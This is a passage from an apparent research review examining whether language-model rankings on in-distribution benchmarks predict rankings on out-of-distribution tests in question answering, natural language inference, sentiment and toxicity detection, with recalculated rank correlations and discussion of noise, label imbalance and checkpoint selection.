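Some evidence suggests that the trend extends to more recent language models. *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) fine-tuned several base models, pretrained on different text, for question answering. It found that their accuracy on SQuADShifts followed the same line when plotted against their accuracy on SQuAD. It also found that the rate at which two models give the same answer follows nearly the same line as their accuracy.

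This second result lets a buyer estimate candidate models' OOD scores from how often the models agree on unlabelled text. The estimates were off by an average of 1.6% on the Times and 3.6% on Reddit and Amazon. An error of 3.6% on a score of 80 is nearly three points, so the method is better for predicting how well a group of models will do than for choosing between models with similar scores.

More recent work tends to compare ways of adapting one model. *PT-MoE* (2025) compares them on Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, using six in-domain and six out-of-domain MRQA sets. With LoRA, the model scores 74.1 F1 on RelationExtraction, which is out-of-domain, and 39.9 on NewsQA, which is in-domain. Scores therefore depend heavily on how hard the test set is, and a buyer can tell how well a model handles a shift only by comparing it with other models on the same set.

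*You Only Pass Once* (2026) suggests that comparing adaptation methods on familiar text can mislead. It tests language models that must either answer or abstain. With Mistral-7B, LoRA scores 0.884 in domain, against 0.760 for a "read direction" taken from the frozen model. Across domains, LoRA drops to 0.638 and the read direction only to 0.738, so the order reverses. Two further comparisons in the paper show the same reversal. Knowing when to abstain is a different skill from finding the answer, so this doesn't contradict the finding that LoRA and full fine-tuning lie on one trend. But it suggests that the trend may not hold for other things a buyer wants from the same model.

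### Training afresh on each benchmark

Liu and colleagues found that rankings agree closely across benchmarks that differ far more than the SQuADShifts sets do. They took 20 modelling approaches from 2016 to 2020, half of them pretrained, and trained each one separately on each of six benchmarks with human-written questions, so all the scores are in-distribution. Tau over the 15 pairs of benchmarks ranges from 0.69 to 0.94, with a mean of 0.84.

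A buyer today would consider only the ten pretrained approaches. The published scores show that the agreement holds among these even without the other ten.

| Pair of benchmarks | Tau, all 20 approaches | Tau, ten pretrained approaches |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD and QAMR (short Wikipedia passages) | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| NewsQA and HotpotQA (facts from two articles) | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| NaturalQuestions (Google searches) and DROP | 0.69 | 0.91 |
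| Mean of all 15 pairs | 0.84 | 0.86 |

The older approaches largely account for the lowest value in the full pool. BERT-base beats all ten of them on NaturalQuestions but loses to eight on DROP. Among the pretrained approaches, ALBERT-xxlarge is first on all six benchmarks, and SpanBERT-large is second on all but NewsQA, where RoBERTa-large beats it by 0.05 points. The pretrained approaches still cover a fairly wide range, from 81.5 to 89.1 exact match on SQuAD, so rankings of models with closer scores would probably agree less across benchmarks.

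The rankings also stay similar with much smaller training sets. With 20,000 SQuAD training examples instead of 88,000, the ranking of the 20 approaches had a tau of 0.94 with the original ranking, and even with 1,000 examples tau was 0.77. A team comparing many pretrained models could therefore label a modest training set for its own domain, fine-tune the models on it and rank them, as long as the test set is still large.

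Liu and colleagues also compared rankings on SQuAD and ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank benchmark built from news articles. ReCoRD leaves out every example that an older model called SAN answered correctly. Approaches weaker than SAN rank differently on the two benchmarks, while those stronger than SAN rank much alike. As with the adversarial sets, keeping only the examples one model got wrong distorts the comparison mainly for models at or below its level.

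Rankings most clearly failed to carry over to an artificial benchmark. Its questions are scrambled pieces of a passage with one word missing, so a model can answer by matching similar words. Approaches without pretraining ranked much as they did on SQuAD, but for pretrained approaches, the tau between SQuAD and a version of the benchmark with Wikipedia passages was −0.19. Pretraining brings little benefit on a task that needs only word matching, so scores on the benchmark don't reflect the differences that matter elsewhere.

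### When the format changes too

NaturalQuestions fits these results least well. In the retrained pool, its rankings have a tau of 0.84 with SQuAD's. But *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) found that, for models fine-tuned only on SQuAD, the rankings on NaturalQuestions and SearchQA had little in common with those on other datasets. The paper's pool combined five of the most downloaded question-answering models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, with others trained for the study.

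Retraining probably accounts for much of the difference. Passages in NaturalQuestions contain leftover web-page tags, and those in SearchQA contain markers between search results. A model retrained on such passages can learn to ignore the tags and markers, but a model fine-tuned on SQuAD has not seen them before the test. Štefánik and colleagues suggest that these two sets may largely measure how well models handle the unusual format. Their pool of models is also different, so the retraining explanation remains a hypothesis, but a buyer can test it with little effort by cleaning the passages and ranking the candidates again.

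Štefánik and colleagues mainly wanted to see whether OOD tests expose models that rely on shortcuts, such as choosing the phrase closest to words from the question. They divided SQuAD's validation questions into those a shortcut can solve and those it can't, and measured how much accuracy each model lost on the second group. Then they compared the models' ranking by average reliance on shortcuts with their ranking on each dataset.

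| Ranking by score on | Tau with the ranking by low reliance on shortcuts |
|---|---|
| NewsQA | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (ID) | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 0.09 |

TriviaQA and AdversarialQA did somewhat better than NewsQA. The rankings were fairly consistent for the weaker models and differed most at the top, where three of the five OOD sets ranked a different model first than the shortcut ranking did. Choosing a model by NewsQA or NaturalQuestions could mean picking one that relies on shortcuts 23% more than the best model, so even a set with a high tau can rank the wrong model first.

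Two OOD sets can also rank models similarly because the same shortcut works on both. A model that relies on that shortcut can rank high on each set, and a buyer would see stable rankings until the model was used on text where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. When Štefánik and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on each of the OOD sets, the models learned many of the same shortcuts as SQuAD models do. The one trained on TriviaQA lost 15.3% of its accuracy where the shortcuts failed, compared with 3.2% for the one trained on SQuAD.

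## Natural language inference: where rankings reverse

Fully fine-tuned question-answering models mostly keep their order when the source of the passages changes. In natural language inference (NLI), however, a whole family of models can rank first on one out-of-distribution (OOD) test and last on another. The clearest example comes from *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, which tracks checkpoints of eight models from the OPT, OLMo2 and SmolLM families.

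The researchers tuned each model with LoRA on at most 128 examples. They kept the pretrained output layer and turned each example into a prompt that ends with "Yes or No?", where "Yes" means entailment. The table below covers the runs tuned on 128 SNLI examples, using the checkpoint with the highest ID accuracy from each run. Each figure is a mean over three runs, with the spread between runs after the ± sign, and random guessing would score 50.

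| Model | SNLI (ID) | MNLI | RTE | SciTail | HANS | ANLI | WNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 94.2 ± 0.2 | 78.6 ± 3.1 | 66.4 ± 0.7 | 74.1 ± 2.8 | 51.4 ± 1.4 | 50.6 ± 1.1 | 50.4 ± 0.5 | 50.6 ± 3.8 |
| OPT 6.7B | 94.3 ± 1.3 | 78.2 ± 6.4 | 66.0 ± 0.9 | 68.8 ± 13.3 | 54.9 ± 2.4 | 51.8 ± 3.1 | 52.2 ± 0.6 | 49.5 ± 2.3 |
| OPT 13B | 95.3 ± 0.4 | 82.0 ± 4.0 | 65.3 ± 1.3 | 70.2 ± 4.2 | 53.4 ± 3.0 | 51.8 ± 1.0 | 49.9 ± 0.4 | 48.6 ± 2.3 |
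| OPT 30B | 96.1 ± 0.1 | 86.0 ± 3.9 | 70.7 ± 2.5 | 76.8 ± 2.3 | 58.8 ± 5.6 | 53.0 ± 1.3 | 52.0 ± 1.4 | 49.7 ± 4.1 |
| OLMo2 7B | 90.6 ± 5.0 | 70.7 ± 11.3 | 61.0 ± 4.3 | 56.9 ± 4.3 | 61.8 ± 3.1 | 56.3 ± 3.7 | 59.3 ± 3.4 | 64.6 ± 3.9 |
| OLMo2 13B | 80.4 ± 2.3 | 61.4 ± 2.8 | 55.8 ± 0.7 | 54.7 ± 2.7 | 57.3 ± 3.2 | 52.3 ± 1.9 | 54.9 ± 0.2 | 54.8 ± 1.7 |
| OLMo2 32B | 98.0 ± 0.1 | 84.1 ± 5.1 | 70.9 ± 1.2 | 60.7 ± 5.8 | 66.7 ± 2.7 | 65.4 ± 2.6 | 73.9 ± 1.0 | 69.6 ± 0.9 |
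| SmolLM 3B | 97.3 ± 0.1 | 90.5 ± 2.5 | 73.9 ± 2.3 | 62.6 ± 4.4 | 68.8 ± 2.3 | 65.0 ± 1.7 | 66.0 ± 2.2 | 76.3 ± 0.8 |

The OPT models all score higher than every non-OPT model on SciTail but lower than every non-OPT model on PAWS. Someone who chose OPT 30B for its SciTail score of 76.8 would get a model that does no better than guessing on PAWS.

### Two groups of tests

The study doesn't report how well the eight models' rankings agree from one test to another, but the printed means are enough to calculate Kendall's tau for each pair of OOD tests. Anyone can recheck these values against the table above. (OPT 6.7B and 13B tie on ANLI, which moves the ANLI values by 0.04 at most.)

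| | RTE | SciTail | HANS | ANLI | WNLI | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| RTE | | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| SciTail | | | −0.29 | −0.32 | −0.43 | −0.29 |
| HANS | | | | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| ANLI | | | | | 0.75 | 0.61 |
| WNLI | | | | | | 0.71 |

The mean rank correlation between tests is 0.31, so about 65% of model pairs are in the same order on any two tests, on average. The tests fall into two groups. The correlation averages 0.73 among HANS, ANLI, WNLI and PAWS, and 0.52 among MNLI, RTE and SciTail. It averages only 0.04 between the groups, about what unrelated rankings would give.

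The ranking of models on SNLI correlates with their rankings on MNLI (tau = 0.79) and RTE (tau = 0.71), but hardly at all with their ranking on PAWS (tau = 0.07).

With eight models, tau between unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of 0.29, so the −0.29 between SciTail and PAWS would be unremarkable on its own. But the whole reversal comes from comparing OPT models with the newer OLMo2 and SmolLM models. Of the 28 pairs of models, 16 are of this kind, and the SciTail and PAWS rankings disagree on all of them. The other 12 pairs compare two OPT models or two of the newer ones, and the rankings agree on ten of those.

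Among the four newer models, the ranking hardly changes from one OOD test to another. OLMo2 13B is last and OLMo2 7B third on all seven. SmolLM is first on five, and OLMo2 32B is first on the other two, ANLI and WNLI. This ranking is nearly the same as on SNLI, the ID test, so someone choosing a model who had already ruled out OPT could have learned most of it from the SNLI scores.

### The same models tuned on MNLI

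The researchers also tuned all eight models on MNLI. In these new runs, the OPT models again take the top four places on SciTail (65.8 to 74.7, against 52.6 to 57.0 for the rest) and the bottom four on PAWS (46.3 to 48.6, against 54.7 to 68.7). Tau between the two tests is −0.57.

The pattern also holds almost without exception with 64 tuning examples. Across both tuning sets, 62 of the 64 comparisons between an OPT model and a newer one on these two tests go the same way. The pattern is weaker with 32 examples, but most of the models have barely learned the task with so few.

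Other features of the SNLI results do not replicate as well after MNLI tuning. HANS now agrees best with RTE, with a tau of 0.79 instead of 0.36, and its tau with PAWS falls from 0.71 to 0.50, so it has in effect changed groups. SciTail and PAWS rank the four newer models in the same order after SNLI tuning but in exactly opposite orders after MNLI tuning. This reversal may well be noise, because the models' SciTail scores after MNLI tuning are within 4.4 points of each other, with spreads of up to 9.5. Only the contrast between OPT and the rest deserves some confidence.

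### Scores near chance and noisy runs

Many of the OPT scores are too close together to rank the models reliably. On PAWS, WNLI and ANLI, the four models score between 48.6 and 53.0, and their order could easily change with new seeds. HANS and PAWS rank three of the six pairs of OPT models in the same order and three in the opposite order, which is the agreement expected by chance. The high tau values in the lower right of the matrix therefore arise largely because OPT stays near chance on these tests and the newer models mostly don't.

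OLMo2 13B also adds to the agreement between rankings, but this agreement is less interesting because the model was poorly fine-tuned. It reaches only 80.4 on SNLI and, when tuned on MNLI, 61.2 on MNLI, both well below the 7B model. A model that has barely learned the task does badly on every test, so OLMo2 13B's low OOD scores give little evidence about how the pretrained model would handle new text after proper fine-tuning.

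The spreads are large enough to make many comparisons between individual models unreliable. OPT 6.7B leads SmolLM on SciTail by 6.2 points, but its three runs have a spread of 13.3. If the spreads are standard deviations, the uncertainty in that gap is about eight points. The family averages are more reliable. On SciTail, OPT averages 72.5 and the other models 58.7, while on PAWS, OPT averages 49.6 and the others 66.3. Noise of this size can reorder models with similar scores, but it is unlikely to produce gaps of 14 and 17 points in opposite directions.

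### Could OPT just say yes more often?

A difference in how readily the families answer "Yes" is a duller explanation than any difference in understanding, and it needs ruling out. Suppose a model pays no attention to the sentences and answers "Yes" to a share y of them. If a share e of the test examples are entailments, its accuracy is

e × y + (1 − e)(1 − y) = (1 − e) + y(2e − 1)

On a balanced test, the second term is zero and the model scores 50, but on an unbalanced one its score depends on how often it picks each label. *Few-shot Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning* (Mosbach, Pimentel and colleagues, 2023) reports that the most common label makes up 50% of HANS, 52.7% of RTE and 71.8% of the part of PAWS built from Quora questions. If most pairs in that part of PAWS are not paraphrases, a model that ignored the input would lose 4.4 points by saying "Yes" ten percentage points more often.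 *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* gives chance as 50 for every test. That is right for random guessing, but a model that favours one label regardless of the input can score well above or below 50 on an unbalanced test.

Removing neutral examples makes such habits more likely to matter. It works for SNLI and MNLI, where it leaves entailments and contradictions. But HANS doesn't separate neutral from contradiction, and its non-entailed hypotheses usually don't contradict the premise. For example, "The judge thanked the pilot" is compatible with "The pilot thanked the judge". A model that has learned to answer "No" only to contradictions would answer "Yes" here and be marked wrong. SciTail pairs are labelled only as entailment or neutral. If the neutral pairs were removed, only entailments remained, and the score is the rate of "Yes" answers.

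A small piece of evidence comes from Mosbach and colleagues, who fine-tuned OPT models on MNLI with the neutral examples either removed or merged into the contradictions, and tested both versions on HANS. Merging gave a somewhat better relation between ID and OOD accuracy, though they describe the two sets of results as very similar. The mismatch in labels probably hurts results on HANS somewhat, but it doesn't look like the main problem.

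The partial correlations between checkpoints, reported next, are positive, which doesn't fit one possible explanation of the family contrast, a habit of saying "Yes". Such a habit would raise OPT's scores on a version of SciTail made up of entailments and lower them on a version of PAWS made up mostly of non-paraphrases. But within a single fine-tuning run, SciTail scores should then rise and PAWS scores fall whenever the model drifted towards "Yes", making the correlations negative.

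Differences in pretraining are the remaining possible explanation. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the source material for a late stage of OLMo2's training includes 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a collection of existing language tasks rewritten as instructions. The developers decontaminated it, but the model could still have been trained on other examples that involve comparing pairs of sentences. This might explain OLMo2's lead on PAWS, but not its poor performance on SciTail. The eight-model comparison also included two methods for detecting test examples in pretraining data, and the results were inconclusive in most cases.

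### Is there really no trend?

The scores in the table reflect differences in model family, size and ID accuracy. To control for these, *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* calculates partial correlations between OOD scores across the checkpoints of one model at a time. Its main finding is that there is no overall trend. The same two tests can have a strongly positive partial correlation for one model and a strongly negative one for another. For instance, the partial correlation between SciTail and RTE is 0.75 for OPT 13B tuned on MNLI and −0.93 for OLMo2 7B.

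The reported coefficients support the claim about size. Averaged over the 21 pairs of tests, the partial correlation for OPT tuned on MNLI is 0.02 at 2.7 billion parameters, 0.11 at 6.7 billion, 0.10 at 13 billion and 0.05 at 30 billion. Neither tuning set generally gives higher values than the other.

"No trend" is a little too strong for particular pairs of tests. With 128 examples, all eight models have a positive coefficient in five of the 42 combinations of a tuning set and a pair of tests. The table gives the range of coefficients for each of these five, and how many stay positive with the other tuning set or with a straight line instead of the study's preferred flexible curve (GAM).

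| Tuned on | Pair of tests | Range over eight models | Positive with the other tuning set | Positive with a straight line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | SciTail and PAWS | 0.46 to 0.93 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| MNLI | ANLI and PAWS | 0.31 to 0.85 | 6 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| MNLI | HANS and ANLI | 0.07 to 0.81 | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| SNLI | RTE and HANS | 0.09 to 0.79 | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| SNLI | MNLI and WNLI | 0.16 to 0.83 | (MNLI is then the ID set) | 5 of 8 |

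About 62% of all the coefficients are positive. If the signs were independent across models, we would expect one such unanimous result among the 42, and five would be unlikely by chance. But the signs are not independent, because the four OPT models share their pretraining data and any two pairs with a test in common share a set of residuals.

The relationship between ANLI and PAWS is consistent in some settings but not in others. After MNLI tuning, the eight coefficients average 0.63. After SNLI tuning, they range from −0.17 to 0.97 and average 0.18, or 0.07 without OLMo2 13B, which has the highest value. With a straight-line fit, the coefficients for three of the four OPT models tuned on MNLI become negative, at −0.46, −0.71 and −0.73. With fewer MNLI examples, the GAM still gives mostly positive coefficients, for seven of eight models at 64 examples and six of eight at 32. ANLI and PAWS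 therefore probably tend to move together after MNLI tuning, but how strongly is very uncertain.

HANS and ANLI have the most consistent positive correlation of any pair. Across both tuning sets and all three numbers of examples, the GAM gives them a positive coefficient in 42 of 48 cases. One possible reason is that both contain many hypotheses for which word matching gives the wrong answer. Because HANS is balanced, a general drift towards "Yes" or "No" can't easily produce the correlation. A straight-line fit gives a positive coefficient in 35 of the 48 cases, but in only 6 of the 16 with 128 examples, where the models have learned the most.

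### What three runs can support

Each coefficient comes from only three fine-tuning runs. Even on the generous assumption that all the checkpoints behind it were worth ten independent observations, a coefficient of 0.31 would have a 95% interval from about −0.40 to 0.79, and one of 0.85 would have an interval from 0.47 to 0.96. Most single coefficients in the study are too uncertain for us to tell whether the true value is positive or negative.

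This weakens the case for "no trend" as well as the case for any particular trend. If two tests had a true partial correlation of 0.3 for every model, estimates this noisy would still vary widely, and some would be negative. The disagreement between models is therefore partly real and partly an effect of small samples. The published numbers aren't enough to separate the two, but ten or twenty runs per model would be. Without those runs, the useful evidence is correlations that keep the same sign across models and settings, and the table has a few.

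The SmolLM results call for the same caution. The researchers report that SmolLM's partial correlations are consistently more positive than those of OPT 2.7B, a model of similar size, and take this as evidence that newer models generalise more stably. The pattern is less consistent when the printed GAM coefficients are averaged.

| Tuned on | Examples | SmolLM 3B | OPT 2.7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 128 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
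| MNLI | 64 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| MNLI | 32 | −0.06 | −0.07 |
| SNLI | 128 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| SNLI | 64 | −0.03 | −0.02 |
| SNLI | 32 | 0.27 | −0.12 |

The two models differ strikingly in the first row, where all 21 of SmolLM's coefficients are positive and no other model tuned on 128 MNLI examples averages above 0.15. They also differ clearly in the last row, but are about equal in the other four. With a straight line, however, SmolLM is ahead after tuning on 128 SNLI examples, by 0.34 to 0.11. One very good setting out of six justifies testing more new models, but it is not yet enough to expect that their OOD scores will rise together.

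### Checkpoints agree where models disagree

The model families rank in opposite orders on SciTail and PAWS, yet this pair of tests also has the strongest result shared by every model when checkpoints are compared. After MNLI tuning, the partial correlation between the two tests is at least 0.46 for each model, while their tau across the eight models is −0.57. The partial correlation is also positive for the four OPT models after SNLI tuning, but only between 0.06 and 0.40.

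The tendency to answer "Yes" therefore can't fully explain the reversal. If it put OPT first on SciTail and last on PAWS by pushing the two scores in opposite directions, they should also move in opposite directions across OPT's own runs, but they don't. A fixed difference between the model families, such as their pretraining data, fits both results better, although nobody has tested this directly on these models.

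This contrast also limits how the checkpoint evidence can be used. Someone tuning OPT 13B on MNLI could reasonably use SciTail results to decide when to stop for the best performance on PAWS, but those results would badly mislead someone choosing between OPT 13B and SmolLM.

### Swings within a run

The choice of checkpoint can matter as much as the choice of model. Mosbach and colleagues fine-tuned seven OPT models, from 125 million to 30 billion parameters, on between 2 and 128 examples. They repeated each setting with ten different samples of training data and tested the NLI models on the lexical overlap part of HANS. In some runs, OOD accuracy rose and fell sharply from one checkpoint to the next. For OPT 13B, it sometimes changed dramatically after about 75 steps, as if the model had switched to a different way of solving the task.

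They then compared rules for choosing a checkpoint. The table shows the average lead on HANS of models tuned on 16 MNLI examples, always measured against the same baseline. That baseline is the smallest OPT model, with 16 worked examples in its prompt and no fine-tuning.

| Model | Checkpoint with best ID accuracy | Checkpoint with best HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 2.7B | 1 point | 4 points |
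| OPT 6.7B | 10 points | 13 points |
| OPT 13B | 11 points | 14 points |
| OPT 30B | 7 points | 17 points |

OPT 30B ranks third under the first stopping rule and first under the second, with the same models, training data and test. Under the second rule, which picks the checkpoints that do best on HANS, OPT 30B's average MNLI accuracy is about five points lower. The second rule also somewhat inflates every model's HANS score, because the same examples are used to choose the checkpoint and to score it. Taking the last checkpoint, a common default, gave good HANS accuracy after tuning on RTE but typically poor accuracy after tuning on MNLI.

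All the scores in the eight-model comparison come from the first rule. OPT's OOD accuracy also swings in those runs, so each of its reported means averages one point from each of three jagged curves, chosen without regard to the OOD tests. OLMo2's curves are much smoother, so its scores depend less on the stopping point. This difference could explain part of the gap between the families on a given test. It can't explain the reversal, though, because the choice of stopping point would have to hurt OPT on PAWS and help it on SciTail, in model after model.

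Such swings also occur with smaller models and larger training sets. Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020), in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*, fine-tuned BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet ten times each. Accuracy on SNLI and MNLI hardly varied between seeds. On HANS, after an adjustment for test size, the standard deviation for BERT-large was 18 times that on MNLI. Over the course of each run, scores on MNLI and SNLI had a rank correlation above 0.95, while most other pairs of tests correlated weakly. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) varied the pretraining seed as well. Its BERT models scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI but differed in how much they relied on shortcuts, and their MNLI scores were a poor predictor of that reliance.

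Zhou and colleagues traced the instability to test examples that resemble each other. The variance of a model's accuracy over N examples has two parts:

variance = (1/N²) × (sum of each example's own variance + sum of the covariances between examples)

If a model gets each of 1,000 examples right in half its runs, and the results are independent, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.6 points across runs. If each pair of examples has a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation rises to 15.9 points, because the variance then includes nearly a million covariance terms. HANS sentences come from templates, so when a model's prediction changes on one passive or relative clause, it changes on hundreds. More fine-tuning runs or more varied examples will steady the score, but a longer test made from the same templates won't.

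A small OOD sample can detect large swings. Mosbach and colleagues scored the checkpoints of OPT 13B on 50 random test examples, and these scores had a correlation of 0.99 with those on the full test set. Fifty examples give a standard error of six or seven points, which is too large to separate two good models but small enough to tell a checkpoint that has collapsed to guessing from one that hasn't.

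A team fine-tuning an NLI model can therefore monitor performance on several kinds of unfamiliar text during training, using 50 labelled examples of each. It should do this for every candidate before ranking them, and keep a separate set of examples for the ranking. Monitoring only one kind would be risky. In OLMo2 7B tuned on MNLI, the partial correlation between SNLI and SciTail is −0.87 with the GAM and −0.85 with a straight line, so a checkpoint that does unusually well on one may do unusually badly on the other.

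## Sentiment and toxicity: one orderly case and one contested case

The pattern in sentiment analysis looks more like the one in question answering than the one in natural language inference. Yuan and colleagues fine-tuned T5 models on Amazon reviews, and scores on all three of their OOD sets (film-review sentences from SST, tweets from SemEval and the adversarial sentences of DynaSent) rose linearly with accuracy on Amazon. In toxicity detection, one of their trends is negative. Models that do better on Civil Comments do worse on AdvCivil, a version of it with typos and distracting sentences added. The sentiment result supports coarse comparisons between models, but the toxicity result may reflect the number of toxic comments in each test set more than robustness.

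### What the sentiment lines imply

Three rising lines favour similar OOD rankings, but as in question answering, scatter around the lines makes the slopes matter. Yuan and colleagues describe lines of this type as flatter than the diagonal, which means that gaps between models shrink under the shift. With a slope of 0.5, for example, a two-point lead on Amazon becomes a one-point lead on tweets. The sampling error of the tweet test stays the same, so a buyer needs four times as many tweets to see the lead equally clearly. (In question answering, the slopes for Reddit and Amazon passages were above 1, so the gaps widened.)

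The sentiment plots are less tidy than this description suggests. Each has two rising lines, a shallow one that mostly fits T5-small and a steeper one for T5-base and T5-large that starts at about 85% on Amazon. The paper doesn't give the slopes, so gaps between strong models may narrow only a little, or not at all. The researchers also removed outliers by hand to make the fits clearer. Removing them is defensible for showing a trend, but models far from the line are the most likely to change rank, so the plots probably make the rankings look more stable than they are.

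Another problem is that the Amazon test set is heavily unbalanced, although the training data have 10,000 reviews per label. *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting* (O'Brien, Ng and colleagues, 2024) reused these datasets and reports that one label covers 32,862 of the 38,904 Amazon test reviews, or 84.5%. The paper's table lists this label as "neutral", but it is almost certainly "positive", since three-star reviews are nowhere near that common. A model that labeled every review positive would therefore score 84.5, only 6.4 points below the fine-tuned T5-large.

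An untuned T5-3B seems to label nearly every text positive. It scores 84.55 on Amazon, 34.27 on SemEval, 37.68 on SST and 33.63 on DynaSent, each within half a point of the share of positive texts in that test set. If the larger models begin training the same way, this might also explain why the steeper line starts near 85.

### How well sentiment rankings agree

GLUE-X provides a second test, with more varied models and only two labels. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned 19 models on SST-2 and tested them on four out-of-distribution (OOD) review sets. Kendall's tau between the models' SST-2 ranking and their ranking by average OOD score is 0.80, but it is only 0.2 among the five best models on SST-2. A straight line fitted to average OOD score against SST-2 score has a slope of 1.28, or 1.02 without the original GPT-2, so the shift doesn't narrow the gaps between these models.

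The labels may limit how finely these tests can rank good models. Human annotators averaged 92.36% on samples of the same OOD reviews, and seven of the 19 models scored higher. Some of the differences between those seven could come from guessing star ratings that the text doesn't make clear.

The GLUE-X average can't show whether models rank in the same order on the four review sites, but Yuan and colleagues report results for each of their test sets separately. Five of their T5 models differ only in training method and score between 90.19 and 91.66 on Amazon. The methods are plain fine-tuning, random edits to the training text (EDA), small perturbations of the word vectors (FreeLB), extra weight on hard examples (focal loss) and softened labels (label smoothing). Focal loss ranks last on DynaSent but first on both SemEval and SST. Tau is −0.4 between DynaSent and SemEval, −0.2 between DynaSent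 and SST, and 0 between SemEval and SST.

Much of this disagreement could be noise. On SST, the five models score within 1.6 points of each other, and with 1,067 sentences, the standard error of a single score is 1.3 points. On SemEval, the scores span 3.8 points over more than 20,000 tweets. Sampling error alone can't explain a spread that wide, but different random seeds might. Either way, a ranking of near-equal T5 variants on one of these sets doesn't help a buyer predict their ranking on the other two.

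The result is better when the models in the pool differ more. The table compares two fine-tuned models with four that were not fine-tuned on the task. Of those four, T0-3B, a relative of T5 trained on many prompted tasks, received only the instruction. The prompts for the other three also included worked examples from Amazon.

| Model | Amazon (ID) | DynaSent | SemEval | SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
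| T5-large, fine-tuned | 90.94 | 47.38 | 49.90 | 75.16 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.63 | 51.11 | 50.93 | 74.13 |
| T0-3B, instruction only | 88.33 | 43.80 | 41.08 | 58.76 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, with examples | 87.75 | 77.18 | 65.26 | 75.07 |
| text-davinci-003, with examples | 84.60 | 74.88 | 68.88 | 77.23 |
| LLaMA-7B, with examples | 84.30 | 55.19 | 42.66 | 59.14 |

Tau between the OOD sets is 0.60 for DynaSent and SemEval, 0.33 for DynaSent and SST, and 0.73 for SemEval and SST. Between Amazon and each OOD set, it is −0.33 for DynaSent, −0.20 for SemEval and 0.07 for SST. Six models are too few for precise values, and the two OpenAI models' pretraining data may have included some of the test sentences. Still, any of the three OOD sets would have been more informative than Amazon for comparing fine-tuned and prompted models. In question answering, too, prompted models did better than their ID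 scores predicted.

O'Brien and colleagues found an even sharper contrast between ID and OOD rankings with three models. Their ID scores on Amazon were too close to choose by, with Falcon-7B (prompted with 16 examples) at 90.49, a fine-tuned BERT at 90.38 and a fine-tuned T5-large at 90.12. Averaged over the three OOD sets, the order reverses, with T5 at 58.09, BERT at 52.05 and Falcon at 46.77. The paper gives scores for each OOD set only after a language model has rewritten the inputs, but T5 still ranks first, BERT second and Falcon third on all three sets, with both rewriting methods and all four seeds.

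### When the candidates have different training data

All the fine-tuned models in these comparisons learned from one source. If the candidates learned from different sources, the ranking can depend on which source each one used. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Domain Transfer in Low-Resource Sentiment Analysis* (2026) trained three-label classifiers for Marathi, an Indian language, on text such as film reviews and political tweets. The models trained on film reviews and on political tweets scored 78.53% and 84.9%, respectively, on their own domains, but both did worse elsewhere. Training on several domains made the scores more even, and choosing complementary domains mattered more than using many.

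However, a model fine-tuned on one category of text isn't always the best on that category. *Investigating Cross-Domain Behaviors of BERT in Review Understanding* (2023) fine-tuned BERT on Amazon reviews of car parts, garden goods and music. No model trained on a mixture of categories beat the car-parts specialist on car parts, but the model trained on all three beat the specialists on garden goods and music. The paper suggests that the specialists overfitted to very uniform training data. A test on car parts alone would have given the wrong impression that specialists generally do best on their own categories.

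### The AdvCivil reversal

In toxicity detection, Yuan and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on Civil Comments also tended to have higher accuracy on Implicit Hate (tweets) and ToxiGen (machine-written sentences about minority groups). On AdvCivil, the results formed two separate lines, and along each one accuracy fell as Civil Comments accuracy rose. The researchers suggest that models improve on Civil Comments partly by learning shortcuts, such as words that usually signal abuse. The attack that produced AdvCivil disrupts those cues while keeping the meaning, so models that rely on them more lose more accuracy.

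The fall appears even among models with similar scores. The table lists the paper's fully fine-tuned T5 models. It omits an ensemble that did worse on both sets and a row that duplicates plain fine-tuning. The paper reports two different sets of toxicity scores for its plain baseline, and the table includes both.

| Training | Civil Comments (ID) | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
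| FreeLB | 85.63 | 63.55 | 62.22 | 67.98 |
| Plain, T5-3B | 86.32 | 60.75 | 63.12 | 70.64 |
| Label smoothing | 86.65 | 57.84 | 62.66 | 67.98 |
| Focal loss | 87.10 | 57.72 | 62.29 | 67.66 |
| Plain baseline, first version | 87.15 | 57.47 | 63.77 | 68.83 |
| Plain baseline, second version | 88.63 | 50.67 | 62.29 | 65.74 |

The model ranking on AdvCivil is the exact reverse of the ranking on Civil Comments, with a tau of −1. A gain of 3.0 points on Civil Comments goes with a loss of 12.9 points on AdvCivil. Implicit Hate and ToxiGen show no such clear pattern. Tau is −0.13 between AdvCivil and Implicit Hate, 0.40 between AdvCivil and ToxiGen, and 0.47 between Implicit Hate and ToxiGen.

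### Could the label counts explain it?

The shortcut explanation has a dull rival. Only 7,777 of the 97,320 test comments in Civil Comments are toxic, according to O'Brien and colleagues, against 672 of 824 in AdvCivil. Let π be the share of toxic comments in a test set, s the share of those that a model flags, and b the share of benign comments that it leaves alone. Then

accuracy = πs + (1 − π)b

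Accuracy is about 0.08s + 0.92b on Civil Comments and 0.82s + 0.18b on AdvCivil, where s is the share of toxic comments a model labels correctly and b is the share of benign comments it labels correctly. A model that starts flagging fewer comments gains accuracy on Civil Comments and loses it on AdvCivil, even if it is no better or worse at telling toxic comments from benign ones.

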